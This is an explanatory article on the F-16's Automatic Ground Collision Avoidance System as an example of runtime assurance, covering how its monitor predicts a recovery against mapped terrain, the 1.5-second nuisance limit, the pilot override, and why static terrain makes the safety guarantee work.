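# Automatic ground collision avoidance and the limits of runtime assurance against armed opponents

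## Runtime assurance and crashes into the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft shortly before it would hit the ground, rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has flown it on F-16s since 2014. It is the best-known fielded example of runtime assurance (RTA), which means monitoring a system while it runs and overriding its unverified controller when that controller is about to break a safety limit.

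Air Force researchers now want to put the same kind of protection around AI autopilots, whose behavior nobody can fully check in advance. Some dangers to a military aircraft resemble a hillside, but an armed opponent, unlike a hillside, can move, hide, observe, adapt, deceive and use weapons. It therefore matters which features of the ground Auto GCAS depends on for its success.

### Why working aircraft hit the ground

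Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a pilot unintentionally flies a fully working aircraft into the ground, according to *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) by NAVAIR, the US Navy's command for developing and buying aircraft. The pilot has lost track of where the aircraft is going or has lost consciousness.

Hard turning can make a pilot lose consciousness by drawing blood away from the brain and toward the lower body. Vision narrows, turns grey and goes black, and then the pilot passes out. Pilots call this G-LOC, for g-induced loss of consciousness. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), it lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs about 15 more to recover. In spatial disorientation, the pilot is awake but misjudges the aircraft's orientation, and in cloud, with no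 visible horizon, may believe the aircraft is level when it is upside down in a dive. The third common cause is target fixation, in which a pilot concentrates so hard on the target that he or she fails to notice the approaching ground. These problems affect fighters more than larger, slower aircraft, which rarely maneuver aggressively at low altitude, as Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out around the time the first F-16s received the system.

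Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. At that rate, more than 900 feet per second, an aircraft at 17,000 feet would hit the ground in about 19 seconds at most, while G-LOC and recovery together take 27 seconds on average. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

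CFIT accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), a notice from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The share of deaths is plausibly higher than the share of losses because a pilot who knows the aircraft is failing can eject, while a pilot heading for a CFIT crash often doesn't know it. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the same 75 percent about a decade ago, when the Air Force had only begun installing Auto GCAS, so the figure probably describes F-16s flying without the system rather than the current fleet. Weber doesn't specify which aircraft or years the 26 percent covers.

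The Air Force first tried to prevent crashes into the ground with warnings. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision avoidance program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. The systems also tended to go off too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. Burns's team concluded that a successful system had to fly the recovery itself and stay out of the pilot's way until then.

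### The parts of a runtime assurance system

An RTA system has three parts. The primary controller is the pilot or program that normally flies the aircraft. The backup controller is a simple, verified controller that only restores safety. The monitor tracks the aircraft's state and triggers the backup controller when the primary controller is about to take the aircraft into a state from which it cannot recover. In Auto GCAS, the primary controller is the human pilot, the backup controller is the automatic roll and pull-up, and the monitor is the software that compares the predicted recovery with the terrain ahead.

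RTA is attractive because engineers don't have to verify the primary controller to the usual standard. Verification means showing that a system meets its requirements, which are strict in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial standard under which designers must guard against any failure more likely than one in a billion. With present methods, engineers usually can't show that a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers meets such requirements. With RTA, they verify the monitor and the backup controller instead. These don't become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complicated, and engineers don't have to verify them again when it changes. Hobbs's co-author Mark Mote described the approach as wrapping a system in something that guarantees safety, where "we have to know nothing about what's actually at the core", as Castrejon reported in *AFRL researcher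 impacts community with runtime assurance*.

Tests of experimental autopilots use the same arrangement, but the human pilot, who is the unverified part in Auto GCAS, is the trusted fallback. Kerianne Hobbs told Castrejon that two aircraft at the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, a Learjet and the X-62A, let new autonomy programs fly within a reduced range of speeds and other limits. If the program exceeds those limits, a human pilot takes control. Both arrangements work as long as the fallback can recover the aircraft from wherever it takes over.

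Hobbs and colleagues attach two conditions to RTA. First, they intend it to add to confidence in the primary controller and warn against using it as a substitute for that confidence. The second condition matters more here. The proof of safety applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft and its surroundings, so the guarantee no longer holds where the real world departs far enough from the model. For a dive toward a mountain, the model needs to include only the aircraft's motion and the mountain's shape.

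Besides safety, an RTA system aims to change the primary controller's commands as little as possible. A monitor that never let the pilot descend would prevent every crash into the ground, but no air force would use it. Pilots had switched off the earlier warning systems for much milder interference.

### A car approaching a wall

A monitor has to detect when the last safe moment has come. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving straight at a wall to explain the three sets of states involved. A state here is a pair of numbers, the car's distance from the wall and its speed toward it.

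The constraint set contains all states that currently break no safety limit. For the car, that means every state in which it hasn't hit the wall. This is too weak a test of safety, since the set includes a car two feet from the wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour.

The safe set contains the states from which a given controller can keep the car inside the constraint set from now on. Suppose that the backup controller brakes at 1 m/s², which is gentle, and call the closing speed v (in m/s) and the distance d (in meters). The car needs v seconds to stop. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it covers v²/2 meters. It stops in time if that is no more than d, which gives the condition

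$$v^2 \le 2d.$$

At 10 m/s the car needs 50 meters. At 20 m/s it needs 200, because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

At 10 m/s and 40 meters from the wall, the car has broken no limit and is still four seconds from impact at its present speed. But v² is 100 and 2d is only 80, so even under full braking the car will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. States like this one lie inside the constraint set but outside the safe set, and a monitor that brakes only when the car reaches one is too late to prevent the crash. In practice, the monitor must act somewhat before the boundary of the safe set. If it checked the car only once a second, the car could travel 10 meters between checks, so the monitor would have to trigger the brakes at 60 meters to be sure of stopping.

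The safe set depends on the controller as well as the wall. With brakes twice as strong, 25 meters would be enough at 10 m/s. If the backup controller can perform only one maneuver, its safe set may leave out states from which another maneuver would have worked. The largest safe set that any allowed controller could achieve is called the viability kernel. The car example is simple partly because full braking achieves this set.

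No short formula like v² ≤ 2d exists for a fighter over mountains. Hobbs and colleagues describe the alternative, in which a computer simulates the backup controller forward from the present state and checks the predicted path. Every point on the path must lie in the constraint set, and the path must end in a backup set, a small set of states from which the system is known to stay safe. For the car, the backup set contains the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup set has to be something like steady flight clear of terrain or a circle it can fly repeatedly.

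The path must end in the backup set because a simulation covers only a limited time, say ten seconds, and safety during that time doesn't guarantee safety afterward. If the path ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, a ten-second calculation supports a conclusion about all later time. A stopped car is in such a state because the wall does not move. The computer checks only a finite number of points along the path, so engineers also need close spacing or a margin to cover the gaps.

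### How Auto GCAS reached the fleet

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, research on automatic recovery goes back to the 1980s, but serious work on an operational system began in early 2007. AFRL, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division and NASA developed it together. A Pentagon directive to cut accidents by up to 75 percent had led planners to focus on the two main causes of aviation mishaps, CFIT and mid-air collisions, and AFRL started with CFIT. Fly-by-wire fighters suited the work because a computer already moves their control surfaces, so the new system could be a software update. The team completed 103 test flights on a modified F-16D before handing its work to the F-16, F-22 and F-35 program offices in 2010.

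The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its later F-16s, Blocks 40 and 50, in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in separate CFIT crashes in the last two months of that year, while installation was under way. Older F-16s had analog flight computers with no software to modify, so AFRL designed digital processor cards to add to them. The F-22 office kept the automatic recovery maneuver but replaced the terrain scanning with a preset altitude. Installation on the F-35A began seven years earlier than planned, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*, and Weber expects the system to eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

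The US Navy took much longer. After the House of Representatives put a provision on the subject into its defense bill for fiscal 2019, Captain David Kindley, the manager of the Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornet program, received orders to pursue Auto GCAS. According to Defense Daily, he told reporters that installing it would not be difficult but that testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". Little followed for years, and crashes continued. Billie Flynn, a retired test pilot who has flone three versions of Auto GCAS, reviewed the investigation of the crash that killed a Navy lieutenant named Bullock and concluded without reservation that the system would have saved him, according to Marine Corps Times' *Could a fighter jet software upgrade have saved this pilot's life* (2024). That is one expert's judgment and can't be tested, but the Navy has since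 acknowledged in its budget documents for fiscal 2026 that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades.

Those documents request $18 million for the work, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). The Navy is extending its aircraft's existing terrain warning system rather than copying the Air Force software. A related system for the Marine Corps' older Hornets came first. Two test squadrons flew it through 177 test points between 2023 and 2025, including 16 flights over desert and mountains to check that it did not trigger unnecessarily, and NAVAIR planned to begin fitting it to the fleet in early 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (September 2026) reports that the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and on the EA-18G Growler, their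 electronic-warfare variant.

Israel is the most recent addition. On December 2, 2026, Tal Galor, head of Lockheed Martin Israel, announced a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip Israeli F-16s, with installation to start "in the very near future", according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Israeli daily Maariv, in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, confirmed the same day that the Defense Ministry had signed the contract.

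All of these aircraft rely on four conditions that also held for the car. Terrain is static and mapped, just as the wall stood still in a place the driver knew. Physics predicts the aircraft's approach to the ground, as it did the car's stopping distance, and one clear maneuver avoids a collision, as braking always did for the car. Any of these conditions may fail against an armed opponent, and each failure undermines a different part of the guarantee.

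## How the system detects a coming crash and recovers

During the Arizona incident of May 2016, Auto GCAS did not intervene for roughly the first 8,000 feet of the student's fall. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor made his first radio call at 12,500 feet, and Auto GCAS took control during his third call, at around 9,000. The cockpit voice switched to "pull up" only at about 8,000 feet, so the aircraft was probably already recovering when this last warning came.

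Auto GCAS is designed to wait until the last chance to recover is about to pass before it takes over. It checks only whether an automatic recovery started now would clear the ground, not whether the pilot is awake. At 12,500 feet a recovery would still have cleared the ground, so the software did not intervene.

### Looking up the ground ahead

The software repeats this test about 12 times a second. Each time, it starts with the aircraft's position, speed and orientation, which come from GPS and from inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that the software then locates the aircraft on a stored map, a grid of ground heights called Digital Terrain Elevation Data. In the F-16's version, neighboring grid points are about 90 meters apart.

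The earliest version used a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, instead of a map. Engineers built it in the mid-1980s to protect test pilots flying low bombing runs in an experimental F-16. The patent *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device* (Bice, Howard and Skoog, 1990) describes a system from this period in which the flight control computer calculates an altitude at which the automatic climb should begin. This works over flat ground, but a radar altimeter can't detect a hillside ahead. In 1992 the engineers switched to the stored map, which let the software look up the terrain several miles away in any direction. Reading the map also gives off no signal, while a forward-looking radar could reveal a combat aircraft to an enemy.

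To save computing time, the software reduces the map to a two-dimensional profile of the ground ahead, with height plotted against distance. It first selects an area to scan, usually a fan with its narrow end at the aircraft's nose. When the aircraft turns, the fan bends in the same direction. In a steep dive, the software scans an octagon instead, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. It then cuts the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each strip.

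This method is conservative because it treats a peak at the edge of the fan as if it stood directly in the aircraft's path. In canyons, a point high on the wall could set the height of a whole strip, and in early flight tests this kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted. The engineers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and shrinks the scan to its smallest shape. This reduced unwanted recoveries, but it also reduced protection because ground outside the smaller scan no longer appears in the profile.

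### Predicting the recovery

The software next simulates the recovery from the aircraft's present condition. The simulated aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, meaning the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. At low speed the wings can't produce that much lift, so the software plans for a weaker pull, down to 2 g.

The software predicts the recovery rather than the current flight path because fighter pilots often dive on purpose. A jet diving at 17,000 feet is on course to hit the ground but has ample room to pull out. A monitor that reacted to the current path would interrupt every steep dive. Simulating the recovery shows whether the aircraft can still pull out in time, which is the test for the safe set in the car example.

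Griffin and colleagues call the next step collision estimation. The software compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain profile, and if any part of the path touches the profile, it requests an automatic recovery, which engineers call a "fly-up". The comparison includes a buffer, a margin of height to cover errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction. Pilots can choose between two buffer settings. According to Hobbs and colleagues, "norm" is adequate for most flying, while "min" shrinks the buffer for low-level flight and gives up some protection.

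Auto GCAS considers only this one maneuver, even where turning around a mountain would take less effort than climbing over it. This is only a small disadvantage for a fighter because it climbs so well. Using a single maneuver lets engineers verify it in advance and leaves the onboard computer less to calculate. Pilots also trust it easily because they learn the same recovery in training.

Mark Skoog, one of the inventors on the 1990 patent, later helped generalize the method for other aircraft. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of slides by Hook and Skoog, breaks the cycle into blocks for sensing the aircraft's own state, sensing the threat, predicting the threat, predicting the escape, deciding and evading. The slides list terrain, other aircraft, weather and missiles as threats. A missile can go into the same diagram as a mountain, but predicting the threat is then much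 harder, because for a mountain the software only has to look up its height.

### Taking over and letting go

Once the software requests a fly-up, the flight control coupler carries it out by sending roll, pitch and yaw commands to the flight controls. The pilot hears a loud tone and sees two chevrons meet to form an X on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight.

If the aircraft is banked 90 degrees or less, it rolls and pulls at the same time. Beyond 90 degrees it is partly upside down, and pulling would drive it toward the ground, so it rolls first and starts to pull as it passes through 90 degrees.

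The coupler then holds the maneuver until the aircraft is on a course clear of terrain. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design. An unlatched system returns control as soon as its trigger condition is no longer true. Auto GCAS triggers when the predicted recovery only just touches the buffered terrain, so if the aircraft then turned upward slightly faster than predicted, the next prediction would clear the terrain, perhaps a fraction of a second into the pull. An unlatched system would then return control with the nose still well below the horizon and the pilot possibly unconscious. The dive would continue until the trigger fired again, and control could switch back and forth all the way down. A disoriented pilot might even push the wrong way while in control.

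The coupler is also required to end the maneuver as soon as the software determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain, so that a pilot who is awake gets control back. An unconscious pilot may not be ready to take over by then, because a pull-out can last only about six seconds, much less than the average G-LOC. But the software keeps repeating its test afterward, so it can trigger another recovery if the aircraft heads down again.

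### How much height a recovery takes

A simplified calculation shows how late the software can start the recovery. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant speed V, in meters per second, and dives at an angle γ below the horizontal. Its load factor n is lift divided by weight, so n is 5 in a 5 g pull. The acceleration due to gravity, g, is 9.81 m/s².

Lift accelerates the aircraft at ng, at right angles to its path. Gravity works against this with a strength of g cos γ, which leaves g(n − cos γ) to bend the path upward. The dive angle therefore shrinks at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V. Meanwhile, the aircraft loses height at V sin γ meters per second. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each small change in angle:

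$$\frac{V^2}{g}\cdot\frac{\sin\gamma}{n-\cos\gamma}.$$

Adding this up from the starting angle down to level flight gives the total height lost in the pull-up:

$$\Delta h=\frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right).$$

For an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s (about 490 knots) that pulls up at 5 g, V²/g is about 6,370 meters and the logarithm is about 0.071, so the aircraft loses about 450 meters of altitude. The pull-up takes just under five seconds.

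The aircraft may have to roll level first. If that takes one second and the dive stays at 45 degrees, the aircraft loses another 177 meters. The whole recovery then takes about 627 meters of height, so it must start at least that far above flat ground. At that height, the aircraft would hit the ground in about 3.5 seconds if it stayed on its present course.

The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so the same pull-up at 500 m/s would take 1,800 meters. At 250 m/s, an aircraft pulling 4 g instead of 5 would lose about 594 meters in the pull-up, or 144 more. A shallow dive needs far less height. At 10 degrees and 250 m/s, the aircraft loses only about 24 meters in the pull-up and about 43 in the one-second roll.

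Because of these differences, one preset altitude works poorly for an aircraft that flies low. An altitude high enough for the 45-degree dive would trigger a recovery on every low-level flight, while one low enough to allow low-level flight would trigger the recovery far too late in the dive. The F-22's preset altitude has to be a compromise between the two.

The calculation leaves out the time a real aircraft needs to build up to 5 g, which adds to the height lost. It also ignores changes in speed, as gravity accelerates the aircraft in the dive and the hard pull adds drag. It assumes flat ground and so ends at level flight, but an aircraft facing a rising slope has to keep climbing. The calculation also omits wind, navigation error and the terrain buffer. The onboard software has to account for effects like these, so it simulates the recovery instead of relying on one formula.

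### Time available and the 1.5-second limit

Engineers use the term "time available" for the number of seconds the aircraft can wait before starting a recovery and still just clear the ground. In the 45-degree dive, time available reaches zero at 627 meters, although the aircraft is still 3.5 seconds from impact, because the recovery needs all the remaining height.

An automatic recovery that started at the last possible moment would leave no room for error. A very early one would be safe, but it would take control from pilots who were about to pull up themselves. The designers therefore counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it started after an alert pilot would already have acted. To apply that rule, they needed to know when alert pilots act.

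Hobbs and colleagues describe the study that measured this. Pilots flew toward the ground at a range of dive angles, bank angles, speeds and load factors, and triggered an automatic recovery by hand when waiting any longer would have felt uncomfortable. Because the maneuver was automatic, differences in flying technique didn't affect the results. After each run, the pilots rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the maneuver felt. They moved to lower altitudes only if the previous run had felt acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues date the study to 1995, although other records of the program put these flights at Edwards Air Force Base between January and October 1997.

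As a result, the designers count a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available. In the 45-degree dive, starting 1.5 seconds early means starting 265 meters higher, at about 892 meters. The system should therefore take over between 892 and 627 meters.

The limit is based on what a small group of test pilots found comfortable, and other pilots may differ. That difference probably helps, because test pilots are likely to tolerate later recoveries than most, so a system that waits until they would have acted should rarely interrupt anyone else. The study helped the designers decide how long the system should wait before intervening. It didn't establish that 1.5 seconds is enough to cover every error in the map, the navigation and the prediction, so the designers had to show separately that the system could do its job within that time.

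The system's job is hardest in shallow dives. At 250 m/s, an aircraft descends only 65 meters in 1.5 seconds in a 10-degree dive, and 33 meters in a 5-degree dive. If combined map and navigation errors put the ground 30 meters too high, this hardly matters in a steep dive, but it uses up nearly all of the 33 meters in a 5-degree dive. This is why low-level flying produces most of the conflict between protecting the aircraft and avoiding nuisance activations, and why pilots have a "min" setting for it.

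The engineers treated nuisance activations as a safety problem in their own right. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) called excessive nuisance warnings the main limitation of the ground collision systems of their day in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*. False alarms are even less tolerable in an automatic system because each one pulls the aircraft up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single false fly-up to make pilots switch the system off.

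Even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each test would be far too high. At 12 tests a second, the software makes 43,200 tests in every hour of flight, so if errors were independent, a false fly-up would occur about every 23 hours. Griffin and colleagues assume that each aircraft flies 300 hours a year, which would mean about 13 false fly-ups per aircraft per year. This estimate is rough because real errors cluster around particular places and maneuvers.

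Engineers can reduce nuisance activations by shrinking the buffers, but this also reduces protection. More accurate predictions can reduce nuisance activations and improve protection at the same time. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* says that changes made after 2010 to the predictions, recoveries, buffers and pilot interface had this aim. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that a Lockheed engineer aboard the research program's final flight saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation. He had worked on the design since 1989 and was not neutral, but the flight he describes was a severe test of the nuisance limit.

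Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that the research literature has given too little attention to nuisance interventions. Their design uses control barrier functions, which measure how far a system is from the edge of its safe set and limit how fast it may approach that edge. Such methods can correct the pilot's commands gradually, whereas the F-16's system switches to a complete recovery maneuver.

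### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three main requirements. In order of priority, it must do no harm, not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. Griffin and colleagues explain that a higher requirement overrides a lower one, so the system becomes inactive if an attempt to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

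Avoiding collisions comes last because an F-16 almost never needs saving, while the software can take over the controls at any point in the flight. A fault that made it act at the wrong moment could destroy an aircraft that was in no danger. If the system wrongly stays inactive, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. The second requirement also supports the third, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots have switched it off. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

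The designers accepted that some preventable crashes would still happen because the system would sometimes be inactive when a pilot was about to crash.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, propose Auto GCAS for small private aircraft. They want regulators to ensure that unsafe behavior is very unlikely and nuisances are rare in normal flying.

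### When the system stays inactive

Several conditions block a fly-up even if the software predicts a crash. Hobbs and colleagues list the main ones:

| Condition | Likely reason for the block |
|---|---|
| Aerial refueling | A sudden pull-up could cause a collision with the tanker |
| Landing | The pilot is approaching the ground on purpose |
| Very low speed | The wings can't produce enough lift for the recovery |
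| Very high angle of attack | The wings already meet the air at a steep angle, and pulling harder could cause a loss of control |
| Failure of a supporting system | The prediction or the maneuver itself could be wrong |

The largest gap in Auto GCAS's protection is during landing. The system goes into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear, and several air forces that fly the F-16 asked for protection in this phase too. According to Griffin and colleagues, most past accidents with the gear down happened because the aircraft strayed from the proper descent path to the runway. The engineers studied a version that would climb away if the aircraft wasn't lined up with the runway, but concluded that it would be hard to integrate and could often trigger during normal landings. They suggested automating more of the landing instead. Because a normal landing also ends on the ground, predicting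 contact with the terrain is not enough to identify a crash in this phase.

Failures of the system's own inputs are more dangerous than a missed recovery because they can make the system cause a crash. If the inertial sensors failed and indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, the recovery algorithm, working as designed, would roll the aircraft onto its back and pull it into the ground.

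To guard against this, the F-16's flight control system contains software called System Wide Integrity Monitors, or SWIM. It checks every component that Auto GCAS depends on and blocks the maneuver if something is wrong. If the position data become too inaccurate, for example, Auto GCAS goes into standby. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common checks for such systems. Software can watch for the regular "heartbeat" signal that a working component sends, and it can reject values outside a reasonable range. The general version by Hook and Skoog checks integrity with the decision to evade and again just before the aircraft carries it out.

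SWIM also makes the system cheaper to build. The coupler can move the control surfaces, so it has to meet the strictest safety standards and run on redundant computers, so that no single failure can take it over. The terrain scan and the prediction can run on ordinary avionics without backups, as long as SWIM catches their failures before the coupler acts on them. On older F-16s, engineers added a processor card for each of the flight computer's four redundant branches. These cards feed in the coupler's commands alongside the pilot's. The engineers didn't have to change the original analog circuits, so they avoided much of the work of recertifying them.

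These checks work well against broken equipment because the software can detect two sensors that disagree or a value that jumps. A wrong value that looks reasonable and agrees with the other data is much harder to detect.

### The pilot's override

Under the requirements, the pilot can interrupt a fly-up, switch the system off and choose the protection level. The system must also tell the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and record data on each one. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch made pilots trust the system more.

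Pilots can interrupt a recovery, so a pilot with spatial disorientation may feel certain that a correct recovery is wrong and fight it. The designers still gave pilots this power because the software can also be wrong, and doing no harm ranks above preventing collisions.

According to Griffin and colleagues, the coupler must also be able to cancel the pilot's inputs at times. Otherwise, an unconscious pilot slumped against the stick could spoil the recovery. The system therefore has to treat a deliberate command to stop the recovery differently from ordinary pressure on the stick.

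Pilots can also start a recovery by hand. On F-16s with Auto GCAS, a pilot who no longer knows which way is up can press a switch to return the aircraft to level flight with its nose slightly raised. Engineers first built this function to help disoriented test pilots, and pilots in the study of the 1.5-second limit used it to start their recoveries. It doesn't use the terrain map, so the pilot has to press the switch while the aircraft still has enough height to recover.

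## Why terrain suits this method

Hobbs and colleagues give a formal version of the test that every simulated recovery has to pass. Let x be the aircraft's present state, and let φ(t; x) be its predicted state after t seconds of automatic recovery. C is the constraint set, which here contains every state in which the aircraft is above the ground. B is the backup set, and T is the length of the simulated recovery. The aircraft is in the safe set if

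$$\phi(t;x)\in C\ \text{ for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T,\quad\text{and}\quad \phi(T;x)\in B,$$

where ∈ means "lies in". For the 45-degree dive at 250 m/s, T is about six seconds.

Repeating this test can protect the aircraft for a whole flight. Once the present state has passed, the monitor predicts the state that the pilot's next command would lead to and tests that state before accepting the command. If the new state passes, the pilot keeps control. If it fails, the monitor starts the recovery from the present state, which has already passed, so a working recovery is always available whatever the pilot does.

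This argument holds only if the set C in the computer matches the real ground, the prediction φ matches the real flight path, and B is in fact safe. Terrain makes all three conditions easier to meet.

### How terrain supports each part of the condition

Because the ground doesn't move, the constraint set C stays the same throughout the recovery. If the hazard could move, the monitor would have to predict a different constraint set for every moment of the simulation. An object that can fly at 250 m/s, for example, could be anywhere within 1,500 meters of its present position after six seconds. A recovery path that cleared a hill at the last check also still clears it now. This matters in a design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, where a computer that can't find a new safe path follows the most recent one it found.

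The backup set depends on the ground staying still for much longer than six seconds. It also helps that terrain lies below the aircraft and has a maximum height. A fighter can fly higher than any mountain, so climbing always leads toward safety, and steady flight above the highest peak stays safe until fuel runs low.

Auto GCAS doesn't climb that far. It returns control once the aircraft is on a course clear of terrain, but there may be another mountain farther along that course, so the recovery ends in a state from which the aircraft could recover again, and the software keeps testing. This guarantee is weaker than permanent safety, but it is enough as long as the software keeps working and the aircraft keeps its speed.

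The stored map lets the software evaluate C without having to detect the terrain in flight. A sensor can miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there, and the software would have to deal with that error within seconds. A map's errors exist before takeoff, so engineers can measure their typical size against better surveys and choose a buffer to match.

The program's history suggests that the map mattered a great deal. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, notes that the system of the mid-1980s worked, but that data storage was not advanced enough to put it on operational aircraft. Griffin and colleagues describe a second delay. The United States and Sweden began a joint program in 1997 to adapt Auto GCAS for ordinary F-16s and Swedish Gripens. The team demonstrated it on a fleet F-16 in 1998, but the necessary changes to the avionics and flight control hardware were too expensive at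 the time. Only after upgrades to the F-16 fleet between 2000 and 2005 could the Air Force add the system without changing the hardware.

A single path simulated from the aircraft's physics is a good forecast, partly because the software itself flies the recovery and doesn't have to guess what the pilot will do in the next six seconds, unless the pilot interrupts the maneuver. The short duration also helps. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions tend to become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer. If the real aircraft accelerated away from the predicted path at a steady 0.5 m/s², it would be 9 meters off after six seconds and 225 meters off after thirty.

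Wind and small errors in the aircraft model still leave a range of possible paths. Hobbs and colleagues account for this by adding a disturbance that can take any value within known limits. The condition must then hold for every path the disturbance could produce. Over six seconds, these paths form a narrow tube around the predicted one, so a designer can simulate a single path and cover the others with a buffer. The limits must be realistic, but the designer doesn't need to know which disturbance will occur.

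A single maneuver takes less work to verify than several. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) explain in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* that the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller must all meet the highest certification level that the protected system requires. Every additional maneuver therefore adds to the most expensive part of the work. Engineers can fly the same roll and pull-up at many speeds and dive angles and compare the results with the prediction. A fixed maneuver also prevents the software from choosing an escape that avoids one slope but leaves no way around the next, because the whole maneuver must pass the test before it starts.

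This advantage depends on the fighter's climb performance as well as on the terrain. A less capable aircraft faces the same static, mapped ground as an F-16 but can't always escape by pulling up. If it can climb at only 5 degrees, it can't outclimb a 10-degree slope and may have to turn away. For this reason, Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, developed and flight-tested a version with several escape paths. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* covers similar work on heavy aircraft and compares sets of three and five escape paths with an optimal solution that avoids the terrain with the least control effort.

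### The ground doesn't adapt, and pilots don't want to hit it

The formal condition leaves out two other advantages of terrain. One is that terrain doesn't respond to the system's design. Griffin and colleagues report that in flight tests, the digital version of Auto GCAS was effective against all past F-16 crashes into the ground with the landing gear up. They helped build the system, so their judgment isn't independent, but testing against past crashes is sound because a mountain that an F-16 hit in 1990 poses the same problem today.

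For the same reason, a fault that engineers find and correct usually stays corrected. The method also doesn't depend on secrecy. Engineers have published the 5 g pull, the shape of the terrain scan and the 1.5-second limit, and publishing them doesn't make the ground more dangerous.

Pilots can adapt, however. Hobbs and Li (2023) write in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and so trust it too much. A pilot who counts on Auto GCAS might fly lower or pull out later than before. Past crashes would then be a less reliable guide to future ones, even though the terrain had not changed.

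The other advantage is that pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so the designers didn't have to decide whose goal should take priority. Hobbs and Li use a definition of trust in which a person expects a machine to help achieve that person's goals. This standard is demanding for a machine that takes over the controls, but Auto GCAS meets it easily. When it overrode the unconscious student over Arizona, it surely did what the student would have wanted.

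Pilots and designers can still disagree about how close is too close, and a pilot who intended to crash could switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues classify protection from people who intend harm as security rather than safety, and Auto GCAS provides only safety.

### Where terrain is less than ideal

If these properties explain the success of Auto GCAS, its protection should be weaker where the properties hold less well. Elevation data offer one way to check. On a grid with points 90 meters apart, the crest of a narrow ridge can fall halfway between two points. The crest is then 26 meters higher than either point if both sides slope at 30 degrees, and 45 meters higher if they slope at 45 degrees. A recovery that barely clears the mapped heights could hit the ridge, so the buffer has to cover the difference.

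A larger buffer can make up for a poor map, but the system then intervenes earlier. This may be why Hobbs and colleagues list the requirement for accurate terrain data under "do not interfere" rather than "prevent collisions".

Towers and wires are harder to handle than terrain. A 100-meter mast or a cable across a valley is as stationary as a hill, but it doesn't appear on a map of ground heights. An earlier F-16 terrain system had a separate database for towers and other man-made obstacles, which people had to enter by hand. Such a database misses anything built since its last update, and if an obstacle is missing from C, a recovery path can pass the test and still hit it. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive is unlikely to hit a mast, because masts cover very little of the ground. The danger is greater for a pilot who spends much of a flight below the height of power lines.

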